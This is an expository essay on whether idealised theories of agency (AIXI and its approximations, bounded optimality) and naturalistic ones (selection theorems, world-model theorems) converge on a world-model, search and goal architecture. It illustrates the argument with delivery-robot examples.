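# Are idealised and naturalistic theories of agency converging on one architecture?

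## Two ways to build a theory of agency, and what agreement between them would mean

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and whose behaviour tends towards some outcomes rather than others. People, cats and chess programs fit this description, and bacteria and companies fit it more loosely. A theory of agency is meant to explain what all such systems must contain, how the parts fit together, and what behaviour follows. Economists, biologists, control engineers and AI researchers have all built such theories, mostly for their own purposes.

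An idealised theory of agency begins with what a perfect decision-maker would do, then adds the limits of real ones, such as finite memory and time. A naturalistic theory generalises from agents that already exist. Both kinds of theory repeatedly produce a similar picture, in which an agent has a world model (information that predicts the results of its actions), a search over possible actions, and a goal that determines which predicted results to pursue. It is an open question whether this picture describes the insides of real agents or is only a convenient way of talking about them, and the answer depends a good deal on how loosely the picture is interpreted.

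### A robot and a door

A robot has three minutes to carry parcels from a mail room to an office. It can go through a door between the two rooms or take a longer route along a corridor. The door is locked on one morning in ten. When it is unlocked, a delivery through it always succeeds. The corridor route takes nearly three minutes and succeeds on only 80 per cent of mornings, because people get in the way. If the robot tries the door first and finds it locked, it has no time left for the corridor.

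Theorists usually describe the robot's environment as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states (where the robot is, whether it still has the parcel, whether the door is locked), a set of actions, and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the robot can see the whole state, the process is fully observed. A policy is the rule, however it is implemented, that maps what the agent has observed to what it does. When the robot can see the lock, the best policy is to use the door if it is unlocked and the corridor otherwise, which succeeds on 98 per cent of mornings.

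Real agents generally see less than that. Suppose the robot cannot see whether the door is locked, but the cleaners who lock it often leave a trolley in the mail room. The trolley is there on 90 per cent of locked mornings and 10 per cent of unlocked ones. The process is now partly observed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the standard definition, which supplements the hidden states and actions with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The agent can use only its history, the sequence of its observations and actions so far.

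A belief state summarises that history as a probability distribution over the hidden states. Before the robot looks round the room, the probability that the door is locked is 0.1. If the trolley is there, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. If the trolley is absent, the probability drops to about one per cent. The corridor is therefore the better choice when the trolley is in view, and the door is better otherwise. A robot that follows this rule succeeds on about 95 per cent of mornings, the highest rate these observations allow.

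Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance on a task. Nayebi uses a normalised version, 1 − V/M, where V is the agent's probability of success and M is the highest attainable probability. A robot that ignores the trolley and always tries the door succeeds on 90 per cent of mornings, so its regret is about 0.06.

Classical results prove that an agent can act optimally by computing a belief state and choosing on that basis but, as Nayebi points out, not that it has to. Our robot can follow the rule "trolley, corridor; no trolley, door", which has zero regret and contains no probabilities. Much of the difficulty in comparing idealised and naturalistic theories comes from this gap between what an optimal agent could contain and what a good agent must contain.

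### Designing one agent or describing them all

In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (2019), John Wentworth, an AI safety theorist, traced the difference between the two approaches to the kind of proof each needs. Someone designing an artificial agent needs an existence proof, which shows that a particular design has the desired properties, even if most other agents lack them. To describe the agents already in the world, a researcher needs a characterisation, which shows that any system with certain properties must also have a certain form. The designer therefore looks for the strongest properties available, while the describer accepts weak ones if they are realistic and cover a wide range of systems.

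Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with finite computing resources so that the probabilities eventually become sensible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, developed it. Wentworth counts it as a major step forward for design. It is not much help in describing existing agents, since bacteria and cats probably do not have logical inductors inside them, and he thinks it debatable whether humans do.

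The two aims also lead people to different questions. How to delegate a task safely to another agent is mainly a question for designers. Describers are the ones mainly concerned with how to find an agent in a mass of physical detail and read off its goals, and with how far agent-like behaviour requires an agent-like architecture. Both camps need to explain how an agent can model a world that is bigger than itself and includes it.

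Other writers call the two branches normative and descriptive. Normative theorists hope for a physically possible version of AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect learning agent. The most ambitious hope among descriptive theorists is to take the weights of a neural network, or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and identify whatever goals and world model they contain.

Wentworth placed most of MIRI's researchers on the design side, but a researcher at the institute objected that it makes little sense to divide the subject there, because agency is the route from the prescriptive to the descriptive, from what an agent should do to what agents end up doing. MIRI had studied agents that act only on formal proofs because it could prove things about them, which didn't require believing that animals work that way. The same researcher held that successive teams at MIRI, with almost no members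 in common, had kept returning to the same target as Wentworth because agency in general is a natural topic that people reach from many starting points.

If that is right, it is already some evidence of convergence. It would be weak evidence on its own, because these people read one another's work, shared a worry about AI, and converged mostly on a set of questions.

Wentworth answered that ideal principles leave out properties that real agents reliably have. Evolution and gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks) tend to find broad optima, where a large region of nearby settings does about equally well.

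Two controllers for the delivery robot could be equally fast even if one works only when forty numbers are exactly right and the other tolerates errors in all of them. An ideal theory ranks them equally, because only performance counts. But a process of small random changes is far more likely to produce the tolerant one. Wentworth suspects that this is why evolved and trained systems so often consist of separable modules. The claim that an ideal theory ranks the two equally seems hard to deny, but the step from tolerance of errors to modules is less secure, and in 2021 he still described the arguments for it as informal.

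Wentworth also cited the Kelly criterion, a rule that sizes each bet to maximise the long-run growth of the bettor's money. People dispute whether anyone ought to follow it. But where bettors reinvest their winnings, those who follow it tend to end up with most of the money, so it can describe the bettors one meets well even if it is poor advice. He claimed that starting from ideal principles makes one miss important properties, and said he had seen no sign that starting from real agents does the same. The MIRI side put more weight on reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself, which is easy to overlook if one starts from bacteria. Both sides agreed that one could probably understand a bacterium's agency without understanding a human's, but probably could not understand a human's without understanding a bacterium's.

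### Selection theorems as a meeting point

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposes joining the two kinds of work through selection theorems, which are results about which properties agents will have if evolution, training or competition selects them for doing well. For example, if an agent will pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A again, a trader can repeat these swaps until the agent has no money left. This is a normative reason not to have such preferences, and if some process removes bankrupt agents, it is also a basis for predicting which agents will remain.

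Wentworth counts coherence theorems, which connect unexploitable choice with maximising expected utility, among existing selection theorems. A theory can also start from observations of living things. Animals that stay fixed to one spot do not usually develop brains, and Wentworth asks whether someone could turn that into a general theorem about agents.

Wentworth wants such theorems to settle what an agent's parts are, what passes between them and the world, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them. Coherence theorems answer the first question well, identifying the parts as a probability distribution and a utility function. On the physical system, they establish only that the agent behaves as an expected-utility maximiser would, which implies nothing about its internal structure. Similarly, the original work on logical induction constructed one logical inductor as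 a market, and Wentworth later extended it to show that every logical inductor is behaviourally equivalent to a market. This was the move from existence to characterisation that he had asked for in 2019, but the result still covers only behaviour. In later work he set out to prove a result about internal structure, namely that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely searches over an internal world model.

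He expects most of the core ideas to end up in a small number of "Fundamental Theorems of Agency", perhaps only one, though he does not think the programme depends on it. A sympathetic reviewer of *Selection Theorems* compared this hope to a known result about sorting. A list of n items can be in n! different orders, and each comparison of two items has only two outcomes, so every method that sorts by comparing, including any not yet invented, must sometimes make at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log n.

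The comparison is good, but it also shows that a theorem can constrain every member of a class without settling their architecture. Merge sort and heapsort both come within a constant factor of the limit, yet they work quite differently. The reviewer also cautioned that coherence theorems confine agents to a type that real ones may not fit.

More recent theorems do support conclusions about internal information. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret on suitable families of prediction tasks must distinguish in memory between histories that call for different predictions. This result depends heavily on the family of tasks, because no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. For example, if the cleaners never locked the door, a robot could ignore the trolley without increasing its regret.

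### Three robots that behave alike

Suppose nobody locks the door for months, and three robots make the deliveries, now without a deadline. One uses a lookup table that lists, for each room, the next room to enter. Another follows an ordered list of rules. If something blocks its way for five seconds, it turns left and follows the wall. Otherwise, if it is carrying a parcel, it heads for the door. The third is a planner, with a map of the rooms and their connections, a stored destination, and a routine that tries out routes on the map and picks the quickest. All three go through the door every morning, and you could not tell them apart from a record of their movements.

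Then someone locks the door. The table robot pushes at it until its battery runs down, because its row for the mail room lists no other action. The rule robot stops, turns left, follows the wall into the corridor and, because of this building's layout, reaches the office. The planner marks the connection as closed, searches again and takes the corridor. The locked door shows the table robot's limitation but does not distinguish the rule robot from the planner. To tell those two apart, one might ask for the parcel to go to the kitchen instead. The planner needs only the new destination, while the rule robot probably needs new rules.

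Engineers have long argued over designs like these. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes reactive architectures, which follow condition-action rules and have no internal representation of the environment, from deliberative ones, which represent the environment and reason about it, and from hybrids of the two. The roboticist Rodney Brooks championed reactive designs because he thought intelligent behaviour develops out of interaction with the world. According to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), such designs are fast and robust when surroundings change quickly, but weak at long-term strategy. *Defining AI Agents* also reports a stronger objection, that a purely reactive agent can act only in situations that someone fully considered beforehand. The rule robot suggests that this is a little too strong, since its builder had to think about obstacles in general but not about this door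 in particular.

### Three strengths of agreement

The robots help clarify what it would mean for an idealised theory and a real agent to agree. The weakest form of agreement is an as-if description, in which the agent behaves as though it had the part in question. Before anyone locked the door, all three robots behaved as though they had the goal of reaching the office and a model in which the door led there. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI agents built on language models, infers goals and working state from the agents' reasoning, tool calls, edits and tests, but explicitly does not treat them as a literal internal architecture. Such descriptions are enough for comparing an agent's behaviour before and after training, but they are not evidence that the agent contains a separate goal.

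Encoded information is a stronger form of agreement, in which someone can recover the content of the part from the agent's behaviour or internal state. If the table robot had a much larger table, with a row for every combination of room and destination, one could use the rows to reconstruct every connection on its routes, which may be most of the floor plan. Several recent theorems about world models have roughly this form. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), they treat an agent as a mapping from tasks to policies and recover the world model by querying that mapping with different tasks. The large table would pass such a test even though no part of it consults a map.

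The strongest form is a working part, meaning that one can locate the part inside the agent and that altering it changes behaviour as predicted. Erasing the corridor from the planner's map changes every route that used it, including routes to places where the robot has never been. Changing one row of the large table changes the robot's choice for only one room and one destination. The rule robot stores neither a floor plan nor the office. It reaches the office because of the wall, although an observer can ascribe the goal of getting there to it.

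Only evidence about the working parts of agents would show that the two approaches are converging on an architecture. Strong evidence would be a world model, search process or goal that causally affects behaviour in agents as different as an animal and a trained network, without anyone having designed it into them. The evidence would be stronger if the part appeared where a selection theorem requires it and could be absent where the theorem does not. A planner that an engineer deliberately built is very weak evidence, because it shows only that the design is possible.

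The strongest evidence against convergence would be an agent that handles a wide range of tasks, including new ones, but turns out on inspection to run on a collection of narrow rules. Another would be if researchers could regularly decode a world model from an agent's internal state but found that altering it didn't change the agent's behaviour. A narrow agent with no world model would be much weaker evidence, because the theorems don't require such an agent to have one. Successful as-if descriptions provide hardly any evidence either way, because the same description fit all three robots.

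The verdict can differ across the three parts. Suppose the planner searches at night, writes the results into a table, and follows the table during the day. Editing the map in the evening changes the next day's routes, so the map is a working part. But the planner does not search during the day, so if someone locks a door at noon, this robot fails as completely as the first one did.

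## The ideal agent and what is left of it at finite size

AIXI, the purest form of the idealised theory of agency, is a single formula that contains a world model, a search over actions and a goal, with no limit on memory or time. Hutter (2003) proposed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a definition of the problem that AI research is trying to solve. He argued that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules define perfect play, but would not do the same for driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to state exactly.

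### The formula

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent outputs an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, which is a number. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) gives AIXI's choice in roughly this form, where the brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(ρ) 2^(−K(ρ)) ρ(o₁r₁ … oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ | a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ)

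The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each ρ is a possible environment, which assigns a probability to every sequence of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. K(ρ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ρ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The sum covers every environment a program can specify, and this weighted mixture is AIXI's world model.

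Suppose the delivery robot considers two hypotheses, that the door is always unlocked and that someone locks it every tenth morning. If the second takes four more bits to write down, it starts with one sixteenth of the weight of the first. For nine mornings both correctly predict an unlocked door, so the ratio of their weights does not change. On the tenth the door is locked. The simpler hypothesis had ruled this out, so it contributes nothing from then on. There is no separate learning step, because ρ has to account for the past as well as the future.

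The search alternates between max and Σ. The agent picks the best action, averages over what might come back, picks the best next action in each case, and so on for m further steps. Because the second max is inside the average, the robot can look at the lock before choosing its route, which is how it reaches 98 per cent when it can see the lock. If it had to fix its route before looking, it could do no better than taking the door every time.

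AIXI's goal is to maximise the sum of rewards in square brackets. It has no description of a desired outcome, such as a delivered parcel, and receives its rewards from outside. Hutter chose this deliberately, because humans will eventually be the environment and will want to decide what counts as good.

AIXI is ideal only in the sense that no policy has a higher expected reward according to its own mixture. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, repeats a proof that in some environments AIXI never comes to match the best policy. At some point it judges its current policy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. Which policy counts as optimal also depends on the mixture's weights. For a given policy, one can construct a universal mixture under which that policy is the only optimal one for as long as its expected reward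 stays above some small threshold, so an agent can satisfy the definition and still be stuck with a rather poor policy.

### Why nobody can run it

No program can compute K or the exact mixture. A program can approximate the mixture ever more closely, but it can never compute how close the approximation is.

The search would be infeasible even with a perfect model. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by 40, so ten steps give 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶. A computer that evaluated a billion branches a second would need about four months to choose one action. Looking twenty steps ahead would square the number of branches.

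Hutter's own reduction, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t units of time per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward the program will obtain. AIXItl keeps only the programs it can prove never overestimate their reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter showed that AIXItl is at least as good, in a precise sense, as any other agent within the same limits. Each decision takes on the order of t·2^l units of time, which for programs of just 100 bits means more than 10³⁰ runs. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) acknowledges that AIXItl is still intractable.

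AIXItl keeps AIXI's goal and its standard for judging a program's value estimates. But it searches over programs, and the program it selects needn't contain a model or a search of its own. That program only has to choose good actions and have a proof that it doesn't overestimate their value.

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first version that a computer could feasibly run, and reported encouraging results on a range of random and partly observed tasks. Monte Carlo tree search replaces the exhaustive lookahead with a sample of possible futures, drawn mostly from the promising ones. Context tree weighting replaces the mixture over all computable environments. It efficiently averages over models that predict the next symbol from a limited stretch of recent history. If that stretch is only a week, the model cannot represent a pattern such as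 the cleaners locking the door on the first of each month. The 2022 paper on logical abstractions eases this limit by letting the designer define the features of the history on which the model runs.

Veness and colleagues' version keeps the world model, the search and the goal as separate working parts, but it is no longer universal. Because they built in that separation, their version shows only that such a design is possible.

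### Replacing search with self-prediction

AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind, search ahead and then train a network to predict the search's results, so that later searches start from better guesses. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues took this approach to its limit in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a second mixture over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. It estimates the reward it would get from taking each available action and then behaving as the policy mixture predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

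The agent now maximises only over its present action. Everything after that is an average, which it can estimate by sampling, whereas AIXI's nested maximisations cannot be handled so simply. Each choice is at least as good as the behaviour the mixture predicted. The mixture then learns to predict the better behaviour, and the next choice improves on that.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under demanding conditions. The environment mixture must include the true environment. The policy mixture must include Self-AIXI's own policy, which is awkward because that policy depends on the mixture. The policy must also be what they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that the agent's expected shortfall after the worst next action is at most c times its expected shortfall after its own next action, where c is less than 1/γ and γ is the discount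 on reward one step later. If γ = 0.99, the first shortfall can be only about one per cent larger than the second. For the two agents to perform equally in the true environment, the environment mixture must also come to predict correctly what would happen under AIXI's policy, even though Self-AIXI collects the data.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the off-policy condition holds outside exotic cases. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objected that it "essentially assumes the conclusion" and gave a counterexample that doesn't look exotic. An agent stands on one island and would get more reward on another. It can swim well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI works out that it would choose to swim, so it jumps. Self-AIXI has never been in the water, so it has no record of what it does there. If it assigns enough probability to choosing to sink, it stays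 where it is and never learns what it would have done.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, built a class of policies that does contain Self-AIXI. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. They kept the off-policy condition. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed it by having Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action. The agent then enters the water sooner or later, and its performance ends up within a small margin of the optimum, which depends on how often it acts at random.

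This kind of guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from the situation it has reached, so a dead agent still meets it, because no policy could do better from there. If a fatal sequence of actions is always available, random exploration will eventually hit on it. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting the strictest standards of this type are certain to die.

So the ideal agent does not need a separate search in the limit, provided it explores and can represent its own policy. Search can still credit the agent with a good action it has never taken, which self-prediction cannot do. But in small experiments, Catt and colleagues found that an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two, so losing this ability need not hurt performance in practice.

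The search may not have gone, however. Catt and colleagues remark that a mixture over all computable policies can represent, within itself, the process of evaluating and improving policies. A predictor might therefore learn to search in order to predict well, and researchers have since looked for this in trained networks.

### Dropping the explicit world model

Kim and Lee went further and removed the environment mixture. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its return (the discounted total of its future rewards) directly from its history and a proposed action, without simulating what the environment will do. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, apart from occasional random actions.

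The main difficulty is that the return over the next H steps is known only when those steps are over, so the agent cannot yet check its latest predictions. AIQI handles this delay by using N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each inserts past returns into the history only once every N steps, by which time the rewards are known. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's shortfall from the optimal policy eventually stays below any chosen margin, if each mixture of predictors includes the correct one. The established agents that already had comparable guarantees all used explicit world models.

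The guarantee holds only in the limit, which the agent may take a long time to approach. For γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires returns over at least 917 steps and random actions on at most one step in 10,000. An agent with four actions would then try a particular pair of moves that it rates poorly only by chance, about once in 1.6 billion steps. An agent with a good world model could evaluate the same pair without trying it.

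AIQI also loses the ability to learn reliably from another agent's experience. Suppose it studies the records of an old robot that always stopped for ten minutes after leaving the corridor. AIQI learns that the corridor leads to late deliveries, even though its own deliveries might be on time if it didn't stop. AIXI can separate the effect of taking the corridor from the effect of stopping afterwards. Hutter proved that AIXI can become optimal from such records whenever any policy can, and Kim and Lee proved that AIQI sometimes cannot.

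Kim and Lee claim only that an agent can do without an explicit world model. AIQI averages over a very broad class of predictors, and some of them may well simulate the environment to predict the return. The theorem means that the designer doesn't have to provide a model as a separate part.

### Agents inside their worlds

Hutter's set-up treats agent and environment as two machines that exchange messages and cannot read each other's working memory. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, described the problems that arise when the agent is part of the world it is trying to model. For example, the computer that controls a robot in a building is itself one of the objects in that building. It is too small to hold a complete model of the building, which would have to include the computer. Heat or a careless engineer can change its program. Other robots may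 run the same program, which would make the robot's choice evidence about theirs.

AIXI handles this badly. It is not computable, so a world that contains an AIXI agent is not among the computable environments in its mixture, and it has no guarantee of learning to predict such a world. Wyeth gives the more practical case of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, so it keeps going back into these rooms with a plan to behave properly. A self-predicting agent can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. The same doubt about its own future actions kept Self-AIXI out of the water, and Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent.

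The obvious remedy is to let the agent predict actions and observations together, as one sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, examines whether this works and reports mixed results. Predictions can fail to converge if the agent's choices are unfortunate enough, though Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether AIXI would make such choices. A reflective oracle solves the convergence problem. Wyeth also found that, with an oracle, a joint mixture over actions and observations is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures. The boundary between the agent's model of itself and its model of the world then amounts to a starting assumption that experience can override.

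Wyeth tried to show that an agent of this kind is nearly optimal if it starts out confident enough that it will keep choosing well. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends joint prediction to several agents. The paper's agents assign probabilities to whole universes that include themselves, and favour universes with short descriptions. Two similar agents take fewer bits to describe than two different ones, so each agent expects others to resemble it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates, whereas a rational player in classical game theory would defect. Some of the agents search ahead and others, like Self-AIXI, rely on learned behaviour, but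 in all of them the model of the self is part of the world model.

None of this makes the agent smaller than its world. The reflective oracle is an idealisation that no finite machine implements exactly, and Wyeth no longer thinks that the theory of AIXI can directly address limits on computation. An agent with AIXI's resources would not need external aids such as a calculator or paper.

### The best program for a given machine

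In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made the limits part of the definition. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better, by a given measure of success, in a given class of environments. The measure applies to the program as a whole, so time spent thinking counts against it. The paper also shows how to find such programs efficiently for one class of architectures. It defines a weaker, asymptotic version too, in which a program may need a machine that is faster by a constant factor to match the best one.

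The definition doesn't require the program to have a world model, a search and a goal as separate parts, and a program with this textbook architecture can do worse than a simple rule. On the robot's original task, the trolley rule succeeds on about 95 per cent of mornings. Suppose a second program computes a belief state, compares the routes and reaches the same decision, but takes twenty seconds to do so. The corridor already uses nearly all of the three minutes, so this robot arrives late whenever it goes that way. The best it can do is take the door every time, which succeeds on 90 per cent of mornings.

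In a building with 100 rooms and a new destination every day, the result may well be reversed. A table covering every combination of room and destination needs 9,900 entries. A map of perhaps 150 connections, plus a short routine for finding routes, takes up far less memory and can still be used to look for another route when a door is locked. Either design can satisfy the definition, depending on how varied the tasks are and how limited memory and time are.

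### What is left of the three parts

When the ideal agent is reduced to finite size, the separate search is the first part to be dropped. Self-AIXI does without it by choosing only its next action, though it needs an adequate model of its own behaviour and has to explore. The explicit world model is dropped later, and an agent without one learns less from other agents' experience and has to try things it could otherwise have worked out. A sufficiently powerful predictor can still search or model the world internally, but only inspecting the agent would reveal this.

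A standard of success remains after every reduction of the ideal agent, but it is not always part of the agent itself. AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI all maximise reward explicitly. A bounded-optimal program may contain no representation of reward, because it can be enough to use the measure of success when selecting the program, as it was for the robot that follows the trolley rule.

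## World models: what theorems about competence prove

Kim and Lee's AIQI has no explicit world model, but several theorems imply that an agent will contain one anyway if it performs well enough and can pursue a wide enough range of goals. Unlike the classical results about belief states, these theorems are meant to prove that a model is necessary.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, whose title states its conclusion, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps something steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Richens, Abel and colleagues point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the proof shows much less than the title claims. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible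 must be deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted the regulator's rule for choosing actions as a model of the system.

However, the rule can be a constant. Suppose a building is so well insulated that leaving the heating on low keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A controller that never changes the setting is then a perfect regulator. By Conant and Ashby's definition, it is also a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

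Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 by making the regulator store its observations before it is given one of many possible tasks. It must therefore keep any information that one of those tasks could require. Storing nothing no longer suffices if some task calls for different responses to different observations. (The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a separate result for linear systems.) The recent theorems also depend on a variety of tasks.

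### Finding a probability from a choice

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment. They first published the result as *General agents need world models*.

Richens and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state, and its deterministic policy maps a goal and the history to an action. Their theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained. Unlike Savage's, it doesn't require the agent's preferences to obey axioms of rationality.

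A basic goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a given action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and a goal's depth n is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest attainable.

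The proof uses goals that force a choice between two incompatible alternatives. Suppose the mail room door sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.7, whatever happened before. A delivery robot must flash either its left or its right light, then push the door 25 times, starting from the mail room each time. It achieves its goal if it flashes left and gets through at most k times, or flashes right and gets through more than k times.

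Once the robot has flashed a light, it has no influence over how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which light to flash. For k = 17, the chance of getting through at most 17 times is 49 per cent, and a perfect robot flashes the right-hand light. For k = 18, the chance of getting through at most 18 times is 66 per cent, so it flashes the left-hand one. An experimenter who raises k from zero therefore sees the robot switch at 18. Subtracting a half from 18 and dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.70 for the probability that the door opens. The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and next state, and recover all the transition probabilities without looking inside the robot or watching it push a door.

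An imperfect robot can choose the worse alternative when the two are close. With a failure rate of 0.5, it might switch at 17, 18 or 19, which would give estimates between 0.66 and 0.74.

For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two steps to the sequence and the light adds one, so 25 pushes give a depth of 51. If P = 0.5 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the error at this depth is at most about 0.105. At a depth of 501 (250 pushes), the error is at most 0.1 even if δ is 0.9. So an agent that reaches only a tenth of the best attainable success rate on very long goals must encode about as good a model as one that reaches nine-tenths of it on shorter goals.

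This is because long goals turn small differences in probability into near certainties, which only a very bad agent would get wrong. If a door opens half the time, the chance of getting through more than 100 times in 250 pushes is about 99.9 per cent. A bet on 100 or fewer succeeds only about once in a thousand attempts, too rarely for even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 to choose it.

The bound is loose for rare events. If a fault happens once in 100 attempts and the depth is 51, the bound still lets an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 have an error of 0.02, twice the fault's probability. The fault has a 78 per cent chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so the best bet is "never", as it would be if the fault were impossible.

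Richens and colleagues give a more natural example of an either-or goal: a maintenance robot can repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer. If the robot is competent, you can tell roughly from its choice which option is more likely to work, but a single choice gives only that comparison. The theorem's precision comes from asking about the same transition repeatedly with different thresholds, and ordinary work may not include anything like that. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would be sufficient, and note that the proof needs only a small subset of the goals up to depth n.

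### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth one, and Richens and colleagues proved that no method could give one. Their second theorem concerns myopic agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Even a perfect myopic policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any given transition probability.

If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so no pattern of choices can rule any of them out. Where actions have different effects, a myopic robot that wants to be in the office after its next move has to prefer the door to the wall, but it needn't encode whether the door opens 60 or 90 per cent of the time. It only needs to encode which action is most likely to achieve each immediate goal, which isn't enough information to simulate what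 will happen.

### An experiment with model-based agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour 500 to 10,000 steps long, using ten agents for each length, each with a different record. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For comparison, an action in a given state had at most five possible results, so their average probability was at least 0.2.

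The agents failed completely at some goals in every condition, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents whose average regret was low. This is encouraging because real agents are also likely to fail completely at something.

However, the agents were model-based by design. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its records and planned with those estimates, while the extraction method used only the agent's choices. So the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model would acquire one. For the agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. Presumably most of the remaining error was in the agents' own estimates, which further queries couldn't correct.

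### Good performance on average

A guarantee that covers every goal is hard for a real agent to meet. Nayebi replaces it with a limit on average regret and allows the policy to be random. The argument rests on a calculation about a bet with two sides, where the better side wins with probability ½ + m. If the agent picks the worse side with probability w, its regret is w × 4m/(1 + 2m). For m = 0.4 this is about 0.89w, so an agent with low regret can seldom pick the worse side. When m is close to zero, the agent can pick either side with almost no regret, so we can infer little from its choices.

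Nayebi applies this to the same either-or goals, averaged over all transitions and all thresholds k. The average error of the recovered model is at most t/√N + δ̄/c, apart from a small term that shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of attempts in each goal and δ̄ is the average regret. The constants t and c depend on m, the smallest margin counted as clear. If m is 0.1, t is about 1.22 and c is about 0.33. With 1,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.01, the bound is about 0.07.

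Longer goals reduce the first term but not the second. In the worst-case theorem, by contrast, a long enough horizon guarantees an accurate model for any failure rate below 1. An agent with low average regret may still perform very badly on a small proportion of transitions, however long the goals are.

An agent can also have low average regret while knowing nothing about its environment's transition probabilities. In an environment with 1,000 states, the probabilities of the 1,000 possible next states add up to one, so the average transition probability is 0.001. An agent that always bets on "at most k" is right about nearly every combination of transition and threshold, and its average regret is roughly 0.001. The model recovered from it assigns zero to every transition and also has an average error of 0.001. Nayebi's bound is correct for this agent, but the model is worthless. Low average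 regret is therefore informative only if it is well below what a constant policy would achieve. For partly observed environments, Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring that each side of the bet is often right by a clear margin. Nayebi also links the problem to the constant policies that undermined the good regulator theorem.

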